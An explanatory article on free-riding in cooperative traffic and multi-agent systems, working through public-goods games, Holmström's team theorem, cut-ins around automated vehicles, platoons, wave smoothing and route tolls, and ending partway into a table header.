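# Free-riding in cooperative traffic control and other multi-agent systems, and how incentives can prevent it

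## What is free-riding in a cooperative control scheme?

Free-riding means enjoying a benefit that others produce without helping to produce it. Economists and philosophers have long studied it in areas such as policing and pollution. It also arises in engineering when separately owned machines or programs have to act together, such as cars at a junction, trucks driving in a close string, or programs sharing a network. Such systems use a protocol, which is a shared rule for what each participant does or reports so that the group does well. An agent is any vehicle, driver, robot or program that makes its own choices. It complies when it follows the protocol even where another action would serve it better. An agent that departs from the protocol in its own interest is a defector, and a free-rider is a defector that benefits from others' compliance.

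Many of the practical cases come from road traffic, particularly from connected and automated vehicles (CAVs), which drive themselves at least in part and exchange data with other vehicles or with the road. For example, two CAVs approaching the same gap can agree by radio which goes first. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic*, expect great gains in safety and efficiency from such joint decisions, but add that existing methods often overlook the participants' individual needs. The driverless taxi services Waymo and Apollo Go already operate in a number of places (*Equilibria in routing games with connected autonomous vehicles may not be strong*, 2025), but CAVs are still so sparse that they seldom find partners for a platoon, a string of vehicles that drive close together under joint speed control. Mu, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Formation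 and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning*, treat this scarcity as the main obstacle to the benefits of platooning.

Even with more CAVs on the road, each one would still need a reason to cooperate. Qin, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Game Theoretic Application to Intersection Management*, reviewed 88 articles on junctions and observed that most traffic management strategies are altruistic. Any participant may have to give up its own interest for the good of the whole, and vehicles often wait for the benefit of others without compensation. An owner who notices this has a reason to prefer a vehicle that does not wait.

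### Ten agents and a public good

Game theory describes such a situation by its players, the strategies available to each, and the payoffs from each combination of strategies.

Suppose each of ten agents can give up 3 units to provide a benefit of 1 unit to every agent, including itself. On a road, a vehicle might wait three seconds to save each of ten vehicles, itself included, one second. The protocol requires every agent to contribute. If all comply, each agent receives 10 and gives up 3, for a net gain of 7. If one defects, the other nine still contribute, so the defector gains 9 and each of the others gains 9 − 3 = 6. If nobody complies, all get 0.

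| Agents that comply | Each compliant agent gets | Each defector gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | – | 70 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 63 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 49 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 42 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 21 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 7 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Each payment costs 3 and creates 10, so the group does best when everyone pays. But only 1 of those 10 returns to the agent that paid. The other 9 are an externality, an effect on others but not on the agent itself. The benefit is also a public good, as Economics Online's *The Free Rider Problem* uses the term, because the group cannot exclude anyone from it and one agent's use leaves no less for the rest.

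If m of the other nine agents comply, an agent gets m + 1 − 3, or m − 2, by complying and m by defecting. Defecting is better by 2 whatever m is, so it is what game theorists call a dominant strategy. This is true for all ten agents, so they all defect and get 0, although each would prefer the 7 it would get if everyone complied.

That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. If one agent complied while the other nine did not, its payoff would fall from 0 to −2. Full compliance is not an equilibrium, because any agent can raise its payoff from 7 to 9 by defecting.

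The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* classes games with this structure as many-party Prisoner's Dilemmas. It also distinguishes two forms of the problem. In the middle rows of the table, some agents contribute and others benefit without contributing. In the bottom row, there is a free-rider problem but no free-riding, because nobody has produced a benefit for others to use. An engineer may therefore find no free-riders in a scheme that has already collapsed.

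The middle rows also show how a scheme can slide from one state to the other. Two defectors get 8 each, more than they would get under full compliance. Three get 7 each, the same as under full compliance. Four get 6 each, which is less than under full compliance, but none of them has a reason to go back, because an agent that returned to the protocol alone would drop from 6 to 4. Researchers who train learning agents study versions of this conflict in which cooperation takes many moves, which they call sequential social dilemmas.

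Some free-rider problems are less stark. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a police service that millions of people pay for. Each has an incentive to enjoy it without paying, but if there were no police, the same person might benefit from joining a local patrol. Free-riding is worthwhile there only because many others contribute. Group size also matters, and road traffic is closer to a large group than to a small one. The encyclopedia traces the point about size to the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project fails without him, but a thousand people cannot.

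### Two ways to measure what a defector gains

In the ten-agent game the lone defector gets 9. There are two natural figures to compare this with, and they answer different questions.

A defecting agent gets 9, whereas it would have had 7 by complying. Its gain from deviating is 2, because it saves the cost of 3 but loses the benefit of 1 that its own payment would have brought it. The compliant agents get 6 each, so the defector's relative advantage is 3. This exceeds the gain from deviating because the defection also lowers the others' payoff from 7 to 6.

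A self-interested agent has a reason to defect only if defecting would raise its own payoff. Suppose that each payment of 3 gave every agent 4 instead of 1. Under full compliance, each agent would get 37. A lone defector would get 36 and the others 33. The defector would be 3 ahead of the others but 1 worse off than if it had complied, so an agent that cared only about its own payoff would comply. Comparing defectors with compliant agents on the road could therefore wrongly suggest an incentive problem.

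The distinction also affects how strong a remedy has to be. In the original game, a charge of 2.5 on defection leaves a lone defector with 6.5, still more than the 6 that each compliant agent has, and the compliant agents may well find that unfair. But the defector would have had 7 by complying, so the charge is enough to remove the incentive to defect.

Published measures do not always distinguish the two. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study games of the same form as the ten-agent example, in which each player's payoff is a shared reward minus a private cost. For two players, they define the degree of free-riding as the difference between the players' costs. This relative measure detects unequal effort well, but it gives zero when both players hold back equally.

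Their own example has that feature. Two robots push an object towards a target, and each robot's payoff falls with the square of the remaining distance and with its own effort. If the robots are risk-neutral, at equilibrium each supplies on average one third of the force needed to reach the target. The sum of their payoffs would be highest if each supplied two fifths. The measured free-riding is zero because neither robot exploits the other, but both still do too little because, like the ten agents, each ignores how its effort benefits its partner.

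### Withholding, taking and misreporting

In the examples of the robots and the ten agents, free-riding means withholding effort. The protocol requires each agent to use resources such as fuel, time or computing power, and the defector leaves that to the others. A truck that never takes the lead in a platoon free-rides in the same way.

In other schemes, agents comply by not taking something, such as a gap in the traffic or a turn at a junction, and a defector takes what the others yield. *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) describes one stakeholder who upgrades a controller to cut its own delay while the rest of the team keeps making sacrifices for the team's worst-off member. Two vehicles cannot use the same gap, so what the defector takes in such a case is not a public good.

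The incentives differ too. Two drivers who both insist on going first may collide, which is worse for each of them than giving way. Game theorists call this kind of conflict chicken, and the Stanford Encyclopedia does not count it as a free-rider problem in itself, since the players are not producing anything together. Under a protocol for taking turns, however, the drivers jointly produce orderly passage, and a driver who never gives way benefits from it while making the others wait. Defecting in this way is still not a dominant strategy, because it benefits a driver only while the others keep yielding, and a defector who meets another defector can lose badly.

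Misreporting is harder to see, because the agent may carry out every instruction it receives. Suppose the cost of paying varies among the ten agents, and an operator asks each agent for its cost. A payment creates a total benefit of 10, so the operator excuses any agent whose cost is above 10. An agent with a true cost of 3 can report 11 and be excused. It then gets 9 instead of 7, the same as an open defector. Qin and colleagues note that most studies of junctions assume complete information, although self-interested players may misreport private information to raise their payoff.

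The problem is much older than connected cars. The economist Bengt Holmström encountered it in his first job, at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. Holmström (2016) recalls in *Pay For Performance and Beyond* that headquarters had built a planning model with thousands of variables to divide investment funds among 20 to 30 factories. The managers who had to supply the data wanted to know which numbers would get their own factory its share. Holmström began to worry about gaming as well as data quality, and proposed that the company abandon the project.

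### Malfunction and sabotage

A vehicle may fail to yield because its sensor is broken, because its owner wants to get home sooner, or because somebody has tampered with it to cause a crash. These cases look the same from the crossing road, but they need different remedies, and computer scientists classify them separately.

Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, divide the machines in a network into three classes. Altruistic nodes follow the protocol even when deviating would benefit them. Rational nodes deviate if and only if doing so raises their own net benefit. Byzantine nodes may do anything, because they are broken, misconfigured, or controlled by someone who values the harm itself. Free-riders are rational nodes. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) makes a similar distinction among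 vehicles that send false messages. Faulty nodes send wrong data unintentionally, while some attackers benefit directly from the attack and others only seek to disrupt.

A fine cannot repair a broken sensor and is unlikely to stop a saboteur who is willing to pay for the damage. Engineers handle such failures with spare components and cross-checks, and assume that only a limited number will occur. Aiyer and colleagues, for example, assume that fewer than a third of the nodes are Byzantine. Engineers cannot safely assume such a limit for free-riding, because if deviating from the protocol benefits rational nodes, it benefits all of them, and they may all deviate at once. However, a rational node returns to the protocol once it no longer gains by deviating, whereas a broken node cannot.

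This makes it important to know who did what, but sometimes nobody can tell. Aiyer and colleagues point out that a node that signs two contradictory messages provides proof of its own misbehavior. A failure to send a message is harder to prove, because the intended receiver can complain but a third party cannot tell whether the complaint is true.

### Holmström's result on teams

In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) proved a theorem about how much damage free-riding can do in groups of workers. "Moral hazard" is the economists' term for the temptation to do less than one's part when nobody can observe it. In the theorem, each team member chooses an effort that the others cannot see. Everyone can see the team's total output, and the members divide exactly that output among themselves by a rule fixed in advance. Under standard assumptions, no such rule makes the efficient level of effort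 a Nash equilibrium.

The ten agents show why. Suppose they form a firm, and each payment of 3 is hidden effort that adds 10 to the firm's revenue. Revenue is 100 if everyone works and 90 if one member shirks. Under an equal split, each member nets 7 when everyone works, but a lone shirker gets 9, so equal shares don't prevent shirking. No other way of dividing all the revenue does either. A member is deterred from shirking only if its pay falls by at least 3 when revenue drops to 90, since shirking saves it 3. Because no one can tell from the revenue who shirked, the pay of all ten must fall by at least 3 each, or 30 in total. But if the members always divide all the revenue, total pay falls by only 10.

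*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives the general proof, along the same lines, for effort that varies continuously. At the efficient point, a little more effort costs a member as much as it adds to the team's output. Members will freely choose that point only if each receives the full value of what it adds at the margin. All n members would then have to receive the whole of the same extra unit of output, which is impossible because there is only one unit to divide. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) explains the intuition through the shirker, who keeps the entire saving in effort while everyone shares the loss of output.

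A team can solve this problem by agreeing to give some of its output to an outsider. Suppose that each member gets 10 when revenue is 100 and nothing when it is lower. A lone shirker now ends with 0 instead of 7, and full effort is an equilibrium. The outsider is needed because, if revenue comes in at 90, the members would rather share it than keep to the agreement and get nothing. Someone who has been promised the money will hold them to the agreement. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) calls this third party a "budget breaker". According to VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*, shareholders can fill the role without monitoring anyone, because they can keep whatever the members do not receive.

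The remedy has three weaknesses. Rasmusen observes that the outsider profits when output falls short, and so has an interest in the team failing. Full effort is also not the only equilibrium, because a member who expects a colleague to shirk would lose 3 by working and get no reward, and may as well shirk too. Finally, the theorem assumes that output depends only on effort, whereas on a real road every participant would lose its reward after a single breakdown, even if nobody had shirked.

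The impossibility result has exceptions. Rasmusen shows that team members can deter one another from free-riding without an outsider if they dislike risk enough or have enough to lose. They agree that after a bad result, a lottery will decide who pays and who collects. The Royal Swedish Academy cites later proofs that a team can often come close to efficient effort with a balanced budget if small departures from the ideal plan make it easier to identify a cheat. The theorem also no longer applies when individual actions are visible. For example, a platoon can record which truck leads, but the average speed on a motorway does not show which drivers ignored the route guidance.

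### Terms for judging a remedy

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns agents' reports and actions into decisions and payments. Economists compare mechanisms by three properties.

A mechanism is incentive compatible if reporting truthfully is each agent's best choice. The operator's rule of excusing everyone with a reported cost above 10 was not incentive compatible. In contract theory, the term also covers hidden effort. Holmström's prize lecture applies it to a payment scheme under which the agent willingly chooses the effort the scheme is meant to produce.

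A mechanism is budget balanced if its payments sum to zero. Suppose the operator of the ten-agent scheme can see who complies, charges each defector 2.5, and divides the money among the other nine. No money enters or leaves the group, and complying is now better than defecting by 0.5 whatever the others do. Holmström's result does not apply here, because the operator can observe each agent's action.

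A mechanism is individually rational if it leaves no participant worse off than staying out. The charge of 2.5 meets this condition only if agents that stay out lose the benefit, in which case joining brings 7 and staying out brings 0. If the benefit reaches them anyway, as cleaner air or smoother traffic would, an agent that stays out while the other nine comply gets 9 and pays no charge. Designers often cannot achieve all of these properties together with an efficient outcome, and this limit arises when trucks in a platoon have to agree on what to pay their leader.

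## How does a driver gain when others yield and keep their distance?

A driver who follows another car at a safe distance needs the gap as braking room, but a driver in the next lane may see it as a space to move into. If that driver cuts in, the one behind has too little room and has to slow down until the gap is safe again.

Suppose that cars in a lane pass any given point 2 seconds apart. When a car cuts in, the driver who yields reaches every later point about 2 seconds later. Ten cut-ins delay that driver by 20 seconds if all ten cars stay in front. That is only about 1% of a half-hour trip, but each cut-in also delays everyone following closely behind. One cut-in ahead of a line of 50 cars therefore delays those drivers by a total of 100 seconds. This delay is an externality, partly offset because the cars that were behind the merging car in its old lane each move up a place.

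Skipping a queue is a clearer case. Suppose 30 cars are waiting in a lane for an exit, and one leaves every 2 seconds. A driver who passes them all and cuts in at the front saves 60 seconds, and the 30 others lose 2 seconds each, so the total delay is unchanged. But if the car at the front has to brake hard and each of the others loses another second, their total loss rises to 90 seconds while the queue-jumper still saves 60. The queue-jumper gains only because the others wait in line, since there would be no line to pass if everyone drove to the front. Where local rules require drivers to use both lanes and alternate at the merge, driving to the front is not defection.

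### Smaller gaps in front of cautious cars

A car that always brakes to avoid a collision is easier to cut in front of than one that might not. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) simulates a self-interested driver who weighs the speed gained by changing lanes against a penalty for driving too close to another vehicle over the next 10 seconds. The driver accepts a gap of about 12 metres in front of a cooperative CAV, because the CAV soon slows down and reopens the gap. The driver waits for about 23 metres in front of a human-driven car, because that car keeps its speed in this model and the penalty keeps growing. Real drivers sometimes slow down for others, so the difference on the road is probably smaller.

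Some evidence of such behaviour comes from outside simulations. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) cites a field test in which 18 participants accepted smaller gaps around automated vehicles than around human-driven ones. It also cites car-following experiments in which drivers treated automated vehicles differently only when they could recognise them by sight. Drivers might therefore find it harder to single out an automated car without visible markings.

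A typical cut-in appears to slow the vehicle behind only slightly. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) reports that, in driving data from Waymo, automated vehicles slowed by an average of 2.42 km/h after a cut-in, compared with 1.42 km/h for human-driven ones. In one example, the gap shrank from 12 metres to 5 over 2.5 seconds, and the time to a collision at current speeds fell to 1.1 seconds before the automated car braked and brought it back above 3 seconds. The averages don't show why automated vehicles slow down more. Drivers may cut in more closely ahead of them, or the vehicles may brake more readily.

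### A traffic game in which defectors lose

If yielding costs time, one might expect drivers who never yield to be the fastest. Paissan and Abramson (2013), in *Imitation dynamics in a game of traffic*, simulated a city in which they were the slowest. The streets form a grid of one-way, single-lane roads without traffic lights. A car moves forward one block per step if the next block is empty. The only rule is to give way to a car coming from the right, which cooperators obey and defectors ignore. When two cars meet, the time each needs to cross depends on what both do:

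| | Driver on the right cooperates | Driver on the right defects |
|---|---|---|
| Driver on the left cooperates | Left 2 steps, right 1 | Left 2 steps, right 1 |
| Driver on the left defects | 3 steps each | 100 steps each |

The 3 steps stand for the confusion when both cars start to cross and one has the right of way, and the 100 steps stand for a crash.

Cooperators were faster on average than defectors at every traffic density, so defectors had a negative relative advantage. But defectors were faster in a city with 75% cooperators than in one with 25%, at least at intermediate densities. This difference shows how much defectors benefit from other people's compliance. It is not a relative advantage or a gain from deviating, because it does not compare defecting with complying in the same city.

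Defectors in this city benefit when others cooperate, but the table shows that each would do better by cooperating too. A driver on the left needs 2 steps by yielding and at least 3 by refusing. A driver on the right needs 1 step against a cooperator either way, and does worse by defecting against a defector. If drivers come from the left and right equally often, and 75% of the others cooperate, an encounter takes a cooperator 1.75 steps on average and a defector 26.5. With 25% cooperators, the figures are 2.25 and 75.5. Even a lone defector among cooperators needs 2 steps on average instead of 1.5.

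The result depends heavily on the assumption that a defector who refuses to yield loses 3 steps. If the defector instead crossed in 1 step while the cooperator waited and crossed in 2, defecting would benefit a driver as long as fewer than about one driver in 200 defected. Above that share, the risk of meeting another defector would outweigh the time saved. This is the game of chicken, which seems closer to what happens when a pushy driver meets a cautious one.

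Paissan and Abramson also let drivers change their behaviour, by copying what they saw most often rather than what worked best. The population settled at about 56% cooperators and 44% defectors from almost any starting point. Cooperators who give way cannot tell whether the other driver would have done the same, so they count such encounters as half cooperation and half defection. As a result, defection persists even though it slows defectors down. When the researchers added a core of drivers who always obeyed the rule, traffic sped up steadily as the core grew, with no tipping point. Education may do more than fines to change drivers who defect out of habit.

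### A traffic game in which overtaking pays

Simão and Wardil (2020), in *Social dilemma in traffic with heterogeneous drivers*, found a real conflict of interest in a simpler setting, a single-lane loop. At each step, a car speeds up by one unit to a maximum of 5, slows if it would otherwise hit the car in front, and sometimes slows by one unit at random. Cooperators stay in line. Defectors overtake whenever they are fast enough to reach a free space further ahead, as a driver might on a country road with little oncoming traffic.

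Defectors, who overtook, were faster than cooperators, who stayed in line, whatever the mix of the two. Their effect on average speed depended on how often drivers braked at random. With cars in 18% of the spaces and a 5% chance of random braking, average speed fell as defectors became more common, so every driver had a reason to overtake even though all would have been better off staying in line. With a 20% chance, average speed rose as defectors spread, so overtaking helped both the driver and the group and did not need to be deterred.

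The damage comes when the overtaking car returns to the lane and the car behind has to brake. This braking spreads back through many cars in smoothly flowing traffic, but only a few where random braking has already broken up the flow. In the extreme case of no random braking, with cars in one sixth of the spaces, a road of cooperators runs at the full speed of 5, whereas Simão and Wardil's formula gives about 3.5 for a road of defectors. However, a single cooperator eventually breaks up the defectors' slow pattern.

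Simão and Wardil measured defectors' advantage over cooperators, which in this case is a fair guide to the gain from deviating. One driver among very many hardly changes how the rest fare, unlike a defector in the ten-agent game, so a cooperator who started to overtake could expect to do roughly as well as the existing defectors.

A repeat of the test used a more realistic model, in which drivers anticipate what the car ahead will do and react to its brake lights. The conflict came back when cars could brake much faster than they could regain speed. This suggests that a driver who overtakes does the others little harm if they leave enough room when moving back into the lane.

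### How often do real lane changes form a dilemma?

Both simulations start from payoffs that the researchers chose. Chung and colleagues instead tried to infer payoffs from 7,636 lane changes that Waymo vehicles recorded in several American cities. For each one, they looked at the vehicle changing lanes and the vehicle directly behind it in the new lane.

They first used an algorithm to sort the lane changers into two groups by ten measurements, such as how long they took and how sharply they crossed the line. It also sorted the vehicles behind them into two groups, by four measurements of speed and acceleration. In each case, the researchers called the gentler group cooperative and the more aggressive group defective. Among lane changers, 69.0% of automated vehicles and 57.9% of human-driven ones were cooperative. Among the vehicles behind, 33.1% of automated vehicles and 26.1% of human-driven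 ones were cooperative.

Next, they estimated the payoffs that would best explain these choices, given the speeds, gaps and accelerations just before each lane change. Their method assumes that drivers usually, but not always, choose the option with the higher expected payoff, taking into account what the other driver is likely to do. All payoffs are relative to mutual defection, which has a payoff of zero.

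Finally, they checked whether the payoffs in each event formed a social dilemma, in which mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection but a driver still has a reason to defect. That reason may be greed, if exploiting a cooperative partner gives a higher payoff than cooperating too, or fear of being the only one to cooperate. A prisoner's dilemma has both, chicken has only greed, and a stag hunt has only fear.

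About 4% of the events were dilemmas for the lane changer and 11% for the driver behind. Many of these were stag hunts, in which a driver who trusts the other to cooperate gains nothing by defecting. Chung and colleagues' counts for each type of game imply that dilemmas with greed, in which a driver does gain by defecting on a cooperator, made up 1.2% of events for lane changers and 5.7% for the drivers behind. Only one of the 7,636 events was a prisoner's dilemma for both drivers. Drivers therefore seem to be tempted to free-ride only rarely in ordinary lane changes, and more often when they are supposed to make room than when they are moving in.

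These percentages are rough. The payoffs come from drivers' behaviour, so they show what drivers seemed to prefer, not how much time they saved. The labels are also uncertain. Cooperative vehicles behind a lane changer slowed by an average of 5.0 metres per second, but some of them may have been braking for a red light. The data also leave out failed attempts to change lanes, in which the other driver most clearly refused to yield. Chung and colleagues present the work mainly as a method, because the Waymo data contain inaccuracies.

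They then simulated repeated encounters with the estimated payoffs. Unlike the drivers in Paissan and Abramson's city, these vehicles tended to copy neighbours of their own type that had done better. Cooperation increased overall at every share of automated vehicles tested. This result is plausible if most lane changes are not dilemmas, but the simulation had to assume that automated vehicles treat one another as they treat human drivers, because the data contained no encounters between automated vehicles.

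In *Evidence and Quantification of Cooperation of Driving Agents in Mixed Traffic Flow*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) also found cooperation in real traffic, but they used the word in a different sense. They studied cars and trucks on the I-80 motorway in California. Cars leave longer gaps behind trucks than behind other cars, so a random mix wastes space. If the two types separate into different parts of the road, both can travel at least as fast as in the mix, and at least one travels faster. Chen and colleagues found this state in 13.83% of the moments they examined.

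No driver has to give anything up for this kind of cooperation, since each can end up cooperating just by looking for a faster place on the road. The figure of 13.83% is therefore consistent with the low share of dilemmas, and is not evidence that drivers resist a temptation to free-ride. The benefit can still be shared unevenly without anyone defecting. Relative to their share of the traffic, trucks received almost six times as much of the saved space as cars, although this estimate is based on only 39 trucks.

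### Who pays for smoother traffic?

On a busy road, a driver who brakes slightly can make the driver behind brake harder, and so on until cars further back come to a halt. This stop-and-go wave travels backwards through the traffic. A vehicle can damp the wave by slowing down early and letting a gap open in front. By the time the vehicle reaches the wave, the cars ahead have started moving again, so it can pass through without stopping. The drivers behind it then have no wave to react to.

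Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*, simulated stop-and-go waves on a circular single-lane road 314 metres long. They modelled the human drivers on data from a real experiment and gave them a preferred speed of about 10.5 metres per second. Waves persisted with 27 or more cars. The researchers then replaced one car with a CAV and looked for the preferred speed that helped traffic most. With 30 cars, the best value was about 6.3 metres per second. At higher preferred speeds the jam remained, and at much lower ones the CAV held everyone up. At the best setting, the CAV raised the average speed of all traffic by 5.6% with 36 cars and by 20.5% with 28.

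The CAV does not lose by driving this way, because nobody can overtake on a single-lane ring. Over time every car covers the same distance, so the CAV benefits as much as the others from the higher average speed. If it went back to driving like a human, the wave would return and slow it down too, so it would lose by deviating, as Hume's two neighbours would. The ring lacks the features that make smoothing a disadvantage to the driver on a motorway, where other drivers can change lanes and no single car determines whether there is a jam.

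Shen and colleagues call their approach computational mechanism design. The simulated human drivers pursue their own goals, but the traffic authority sets the CAV's preferred speed, and the CAV obeys. The method finds the best instruction for an obedient vehicle, but an owner might not choose to follow it. They acknowledge this problem when they consider sending recommended speeds to ordinary cars with adaptive cruise control, which would depend on an "unproven willingness" to follow the advice. They also suggest a speed advisory for all traffic, which would work best in their simulations if enough drivers followed it.

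In *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) used nine weeks of morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville to estimate the possible savings from smoother driving. They reconstructed more than 500,000 trips from camera data and calculated a smoother version of each. The smoothed car had to start and finish at the same times as the original, and could never be ahead of it or more than 0.1 miles (about 160 metres) behind. For passenger cars, this reduced carbon dioxide emissions by 9.80% to 14.08%, depending on the lane. Carbon dioxide and fuel use are equivalent in the emissions model, so the car's owner would save about the same share of fuel.

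On these figures, an owner would have a selfish reason to smooth traffic, because the car uses less fuel and arrives no later. But the calculation assumes that the gap stays empty. Ji and colleagues point out that in earlier field experiments other drivers moved into such gaps, and impatient drivers behind followed too closely. At 10 metres per second, a 160-metre gap takes 16 seconds to cover, so it has room for about eight cars at 2-second intervals. If eight cars moved in and stayed, the smoothing driver would arrive about 16 seconds later and would have to slow down again to reopen the gap. The drivers behind would enjoy smoother traffic without opening a gap themselves. They free-ride in the strict sense, and so do the drivers who fill the gap and use up the space meant to absorb the wave.

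Shorter gaps leave less room for other cars to cut in. An extra gap of 0.02 miles, or 32 metres, still cut emissions by 6% to 11%, and at the same speed it has room for only one or two more cars. The earlier estimates that Ji and colleagues list range from 2% to 35%. None of them limits the gap, so some are probably higher than a driver could achieve when others cut in.

The owner's saving also depends on the vehicle and the traffic. With a gap of up to 0.1 miles, emissions fell by 11% to 13% for light vehicles but by 26% to 32% for heavy trucks, which use far more energy each time they speed up. Smoothing may therefore be worth some time lost to cut-ins for a haulage company but not for a commuter. On a day when an accident closed several lanes, the average saving for cars was only 2.5%, because a vehicle could not smooth out such deep jams without leaving a much larger gap.

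### Why safe platoons still reward cut-ins

Platoons face the same problem, although their vehicles drive closer together. *Distributed Cooperative Control and Optimization of Connected Automated Vehicles Platoon* (Wang and Su, 2022) describes a controller for platoons that meet human drivers who want to cut in. The leading vehicle collects the positions and speeds of nearby cars by radio and predicts their paths, treating each driver as either "courteous" or "rude". It decides whether the platoon should keep cruising or make way, and plans its own speed accordingly. The other vehicles follow the leader and adjust the gaps between them.

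The controller keeps the gaps small to discourage cut-ins, but if a driver moves in anyway, the platoon yields. Yielding is the right response to the immediate danger. Wang and Su cite official estimates of 240,000 to 610,000 crashes a year in the United States related to lane changes, and a platoon that didn't brake would endanger its own passengers as well as the intruder.

But yielding also lets a driver who forces his way in take the place, while a courteous driver who waits for a larger gap stays outside. A controller that puts safety first is like a player in a game of chicken who is certain to swerve, and so can always be exploited. Better prediction makes cutting in safer for everyone, including the driver who does it, and may therefore make it more attractive. Wang and Su note a similar problem with platoons, where opening larger gaps for safety gives human drivers more chances to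 change lanes.

The platoon can leave fewer openings by driving closer together, as far as its brakes and radio links allow, but it cannot remove the incentive to cut in by threatening to cause a crash. Any penalty has to come later, from someone who can identify the car and penalize its driver by at least as much as the driver gained. Without such a penalty, drivers will still have the same reason to cut in as long as the platoon's vehicles brake as they should.

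## What happens when some drivers ignore route guidance?

A driver who ignores route guidance delays people who may be kilometres away and never see the car responsible, whereas a driver who cuts in delays the people directly behind. A city could use guidance to lower the total travel time of all its drivers, but some of them would then have to take a slower road so that others could drive faster. Navigation apps avoid this conflict by recommending the quickest route to each user, but that route can then fill up until it is no quicker than the others.

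### Two roads and 100 drivers

Suppose 100 drivers travel every morning from the same suburb to the same city centre. Road A always takes 60 minutes. Road B is shorter but narrow, and each driver on it adds 0.6 minutes to everyone's trip, so it takes 6 minutes with 10 drivers and 60 minutes with 100.

If all drivers choose for themselves, they all take B and the trip takes 60 minutes. Nobody can save time by moving to A, so this is a Nash equilibrium, which traffic engineers call a user equilibrium. The system optimum, the plan with the lowest total travel time, sends 50 drivers along each road. The trip then takes 30 minutes on B and 60 on A, an average of 45.

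Suppose one driver switches from route A to route B. B then takes 30.6 minutes with 51 drivers, so the defector saves 29.4 minutes. The 50 drivers already on B each lose 0.6 minutes, or 30 minutes in total. The table shows what happens as more drivers defect.

| Drivers on A | Minutes on B | Average minutes | Saved by the next driver to switch to B | Total delay this causes to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
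| 50 | 30 | 45 | 29.4 | 30 |
| 40 | 36 | 45.6 | 23.4 | 36 |
| 30 | 42 | 47.4 | 17.4 | 42 |
| 20 | 48 | 50.4 | 11.4 | 48 |
| 10 | 54 | 54.6 | 5.4 | 54 |
| 0 | 60 | 60 | – | – |

The first few defectors do little harm overall, because they save almost as much time as other drivers lose. Ten of them raise the average travel time by only 0.6 minutes. Later defectors save less time and delay others more, but they still benefit from switching until only one driver is left on A.

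With 20 drivers on A, the average is 50.4 minutes, still well below the 60 minutes drivers would need without a plan. But those 20 drivers take the full 60 minutes, so the other 80 get the whole benefit. A driver whom the plan always sends along A gains nothing from it, whereas in the game with ten agents, everyone was better off under full compliance than under none.

The gain from deviating is also larger than the relative advantage this time, whereas before it was smaller. The lone defector saves 29.4 minutes by deviating but is only 14.6 minutes faster than the average compliant driver, because half of the compliant drivers are also on B. A city that compared defectors with compliant drivers would underestimate the incentive to deviate by about half.

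The price of anarchy is the total travel time when drivers choose selfishly, divided by the total under the best plan. Here it is 60/45, or 4/3. This example is a scaled-up version of a network that the economist Arthur Pigou described in 1920, for which *Fighting for Routes* (2023) gives the same value. In real road networks, the ratio is usually much closer to 1. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair* (Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues, 2025) reports values from 1.01 to 1.04 in five networks, although it cites earlier work with values of up to 1.3.

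### A toll equal to the delay

A driver who moves from A to B has no reason to consider the 30 minutes of delay to others. A marginal-cost toll charges each driver for that delay. If every driver values an hour at €20, the right toll on B is €10. Taking B then means 30 minutes of travel plus a toll worth another 30 minutes, which together equal the 60 minutes for A. A driver who switches from A to B pays the toll and travels for 30.6 minutes, ending up 0.6 minutes worse off.

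The operator does not have to tell anyone which road to take, because drivers will adjust on their own. If fewer than 50 are on B, it is the better choice even with the toll, and more drivers will take it. If more than 50 are on B, some will switch to A. The toll does not have to be exactly right. A toll worth only 15 minutes would leave 75 drivers on B and lower the average travel time to 48.75 minutes, achieving three quarters of the possible saving.

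But the toll alone makes no driver better off. Travel time plus any toll is still worth 60 minutes to each driver, the same as when all 100 took B, and the operator collects the benefit as revenue worth 1,500 minutes. If the operator divides this equally among all 100 drivers, each receives 15 minutes' worth, which reduces their total to 45. The scheme is then budget balanced and leaves everyone better off than before. Drivers who expect the operator to keep the money have good reason to oppose the toll.

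In *Traffic Optimization for a Mixture of Self-Interested and Compliant Agents* (2018), Sharon, Albert and colleagues regard such opposition as the main obstacle to tolling every road. They suggest paying drivers to join a voluntary toll scheme instead, and ask how many would have to join.

### How many drivers have to comply?

On the two roads, 50 of the 100 drivers have to comply. The other 50 can choose freely because they will choose B, where the best plan would send them anyway. Getting more drivers to comply would bring no further benefit.

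For a whole city, Sharon and colleagues first compute the traffic on every road under the best plan. They then look for routes that fit the plan and that self-interested drivers would take anyway. Such a route must be at least as quick as any other between the same two points. It must also have the lowest marginal cost, which is the driver's own travel time plus the delay to others, because the best plan uses only such routes. The researchers then use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to put as many drivers as possible on these routes without exceeding the plan's traffic on any road. The remaining drivers have to comply with the route guidance.

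The condition on marginal cost is easy to overlook. In a 2017 version of the paper, Sharon and colleagues give a small example in which one route is among the quickest for certain drivers, but the best plan sends none of them that way. Allowing that route in the calculation would give 2.63 units as the amount of self-interested traffic the plan can accommodate, instead of the correct 1.63.

They applied the method to six standard test networks:

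| Network | Road links | Total travel time saved by the best plan | Drivers who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
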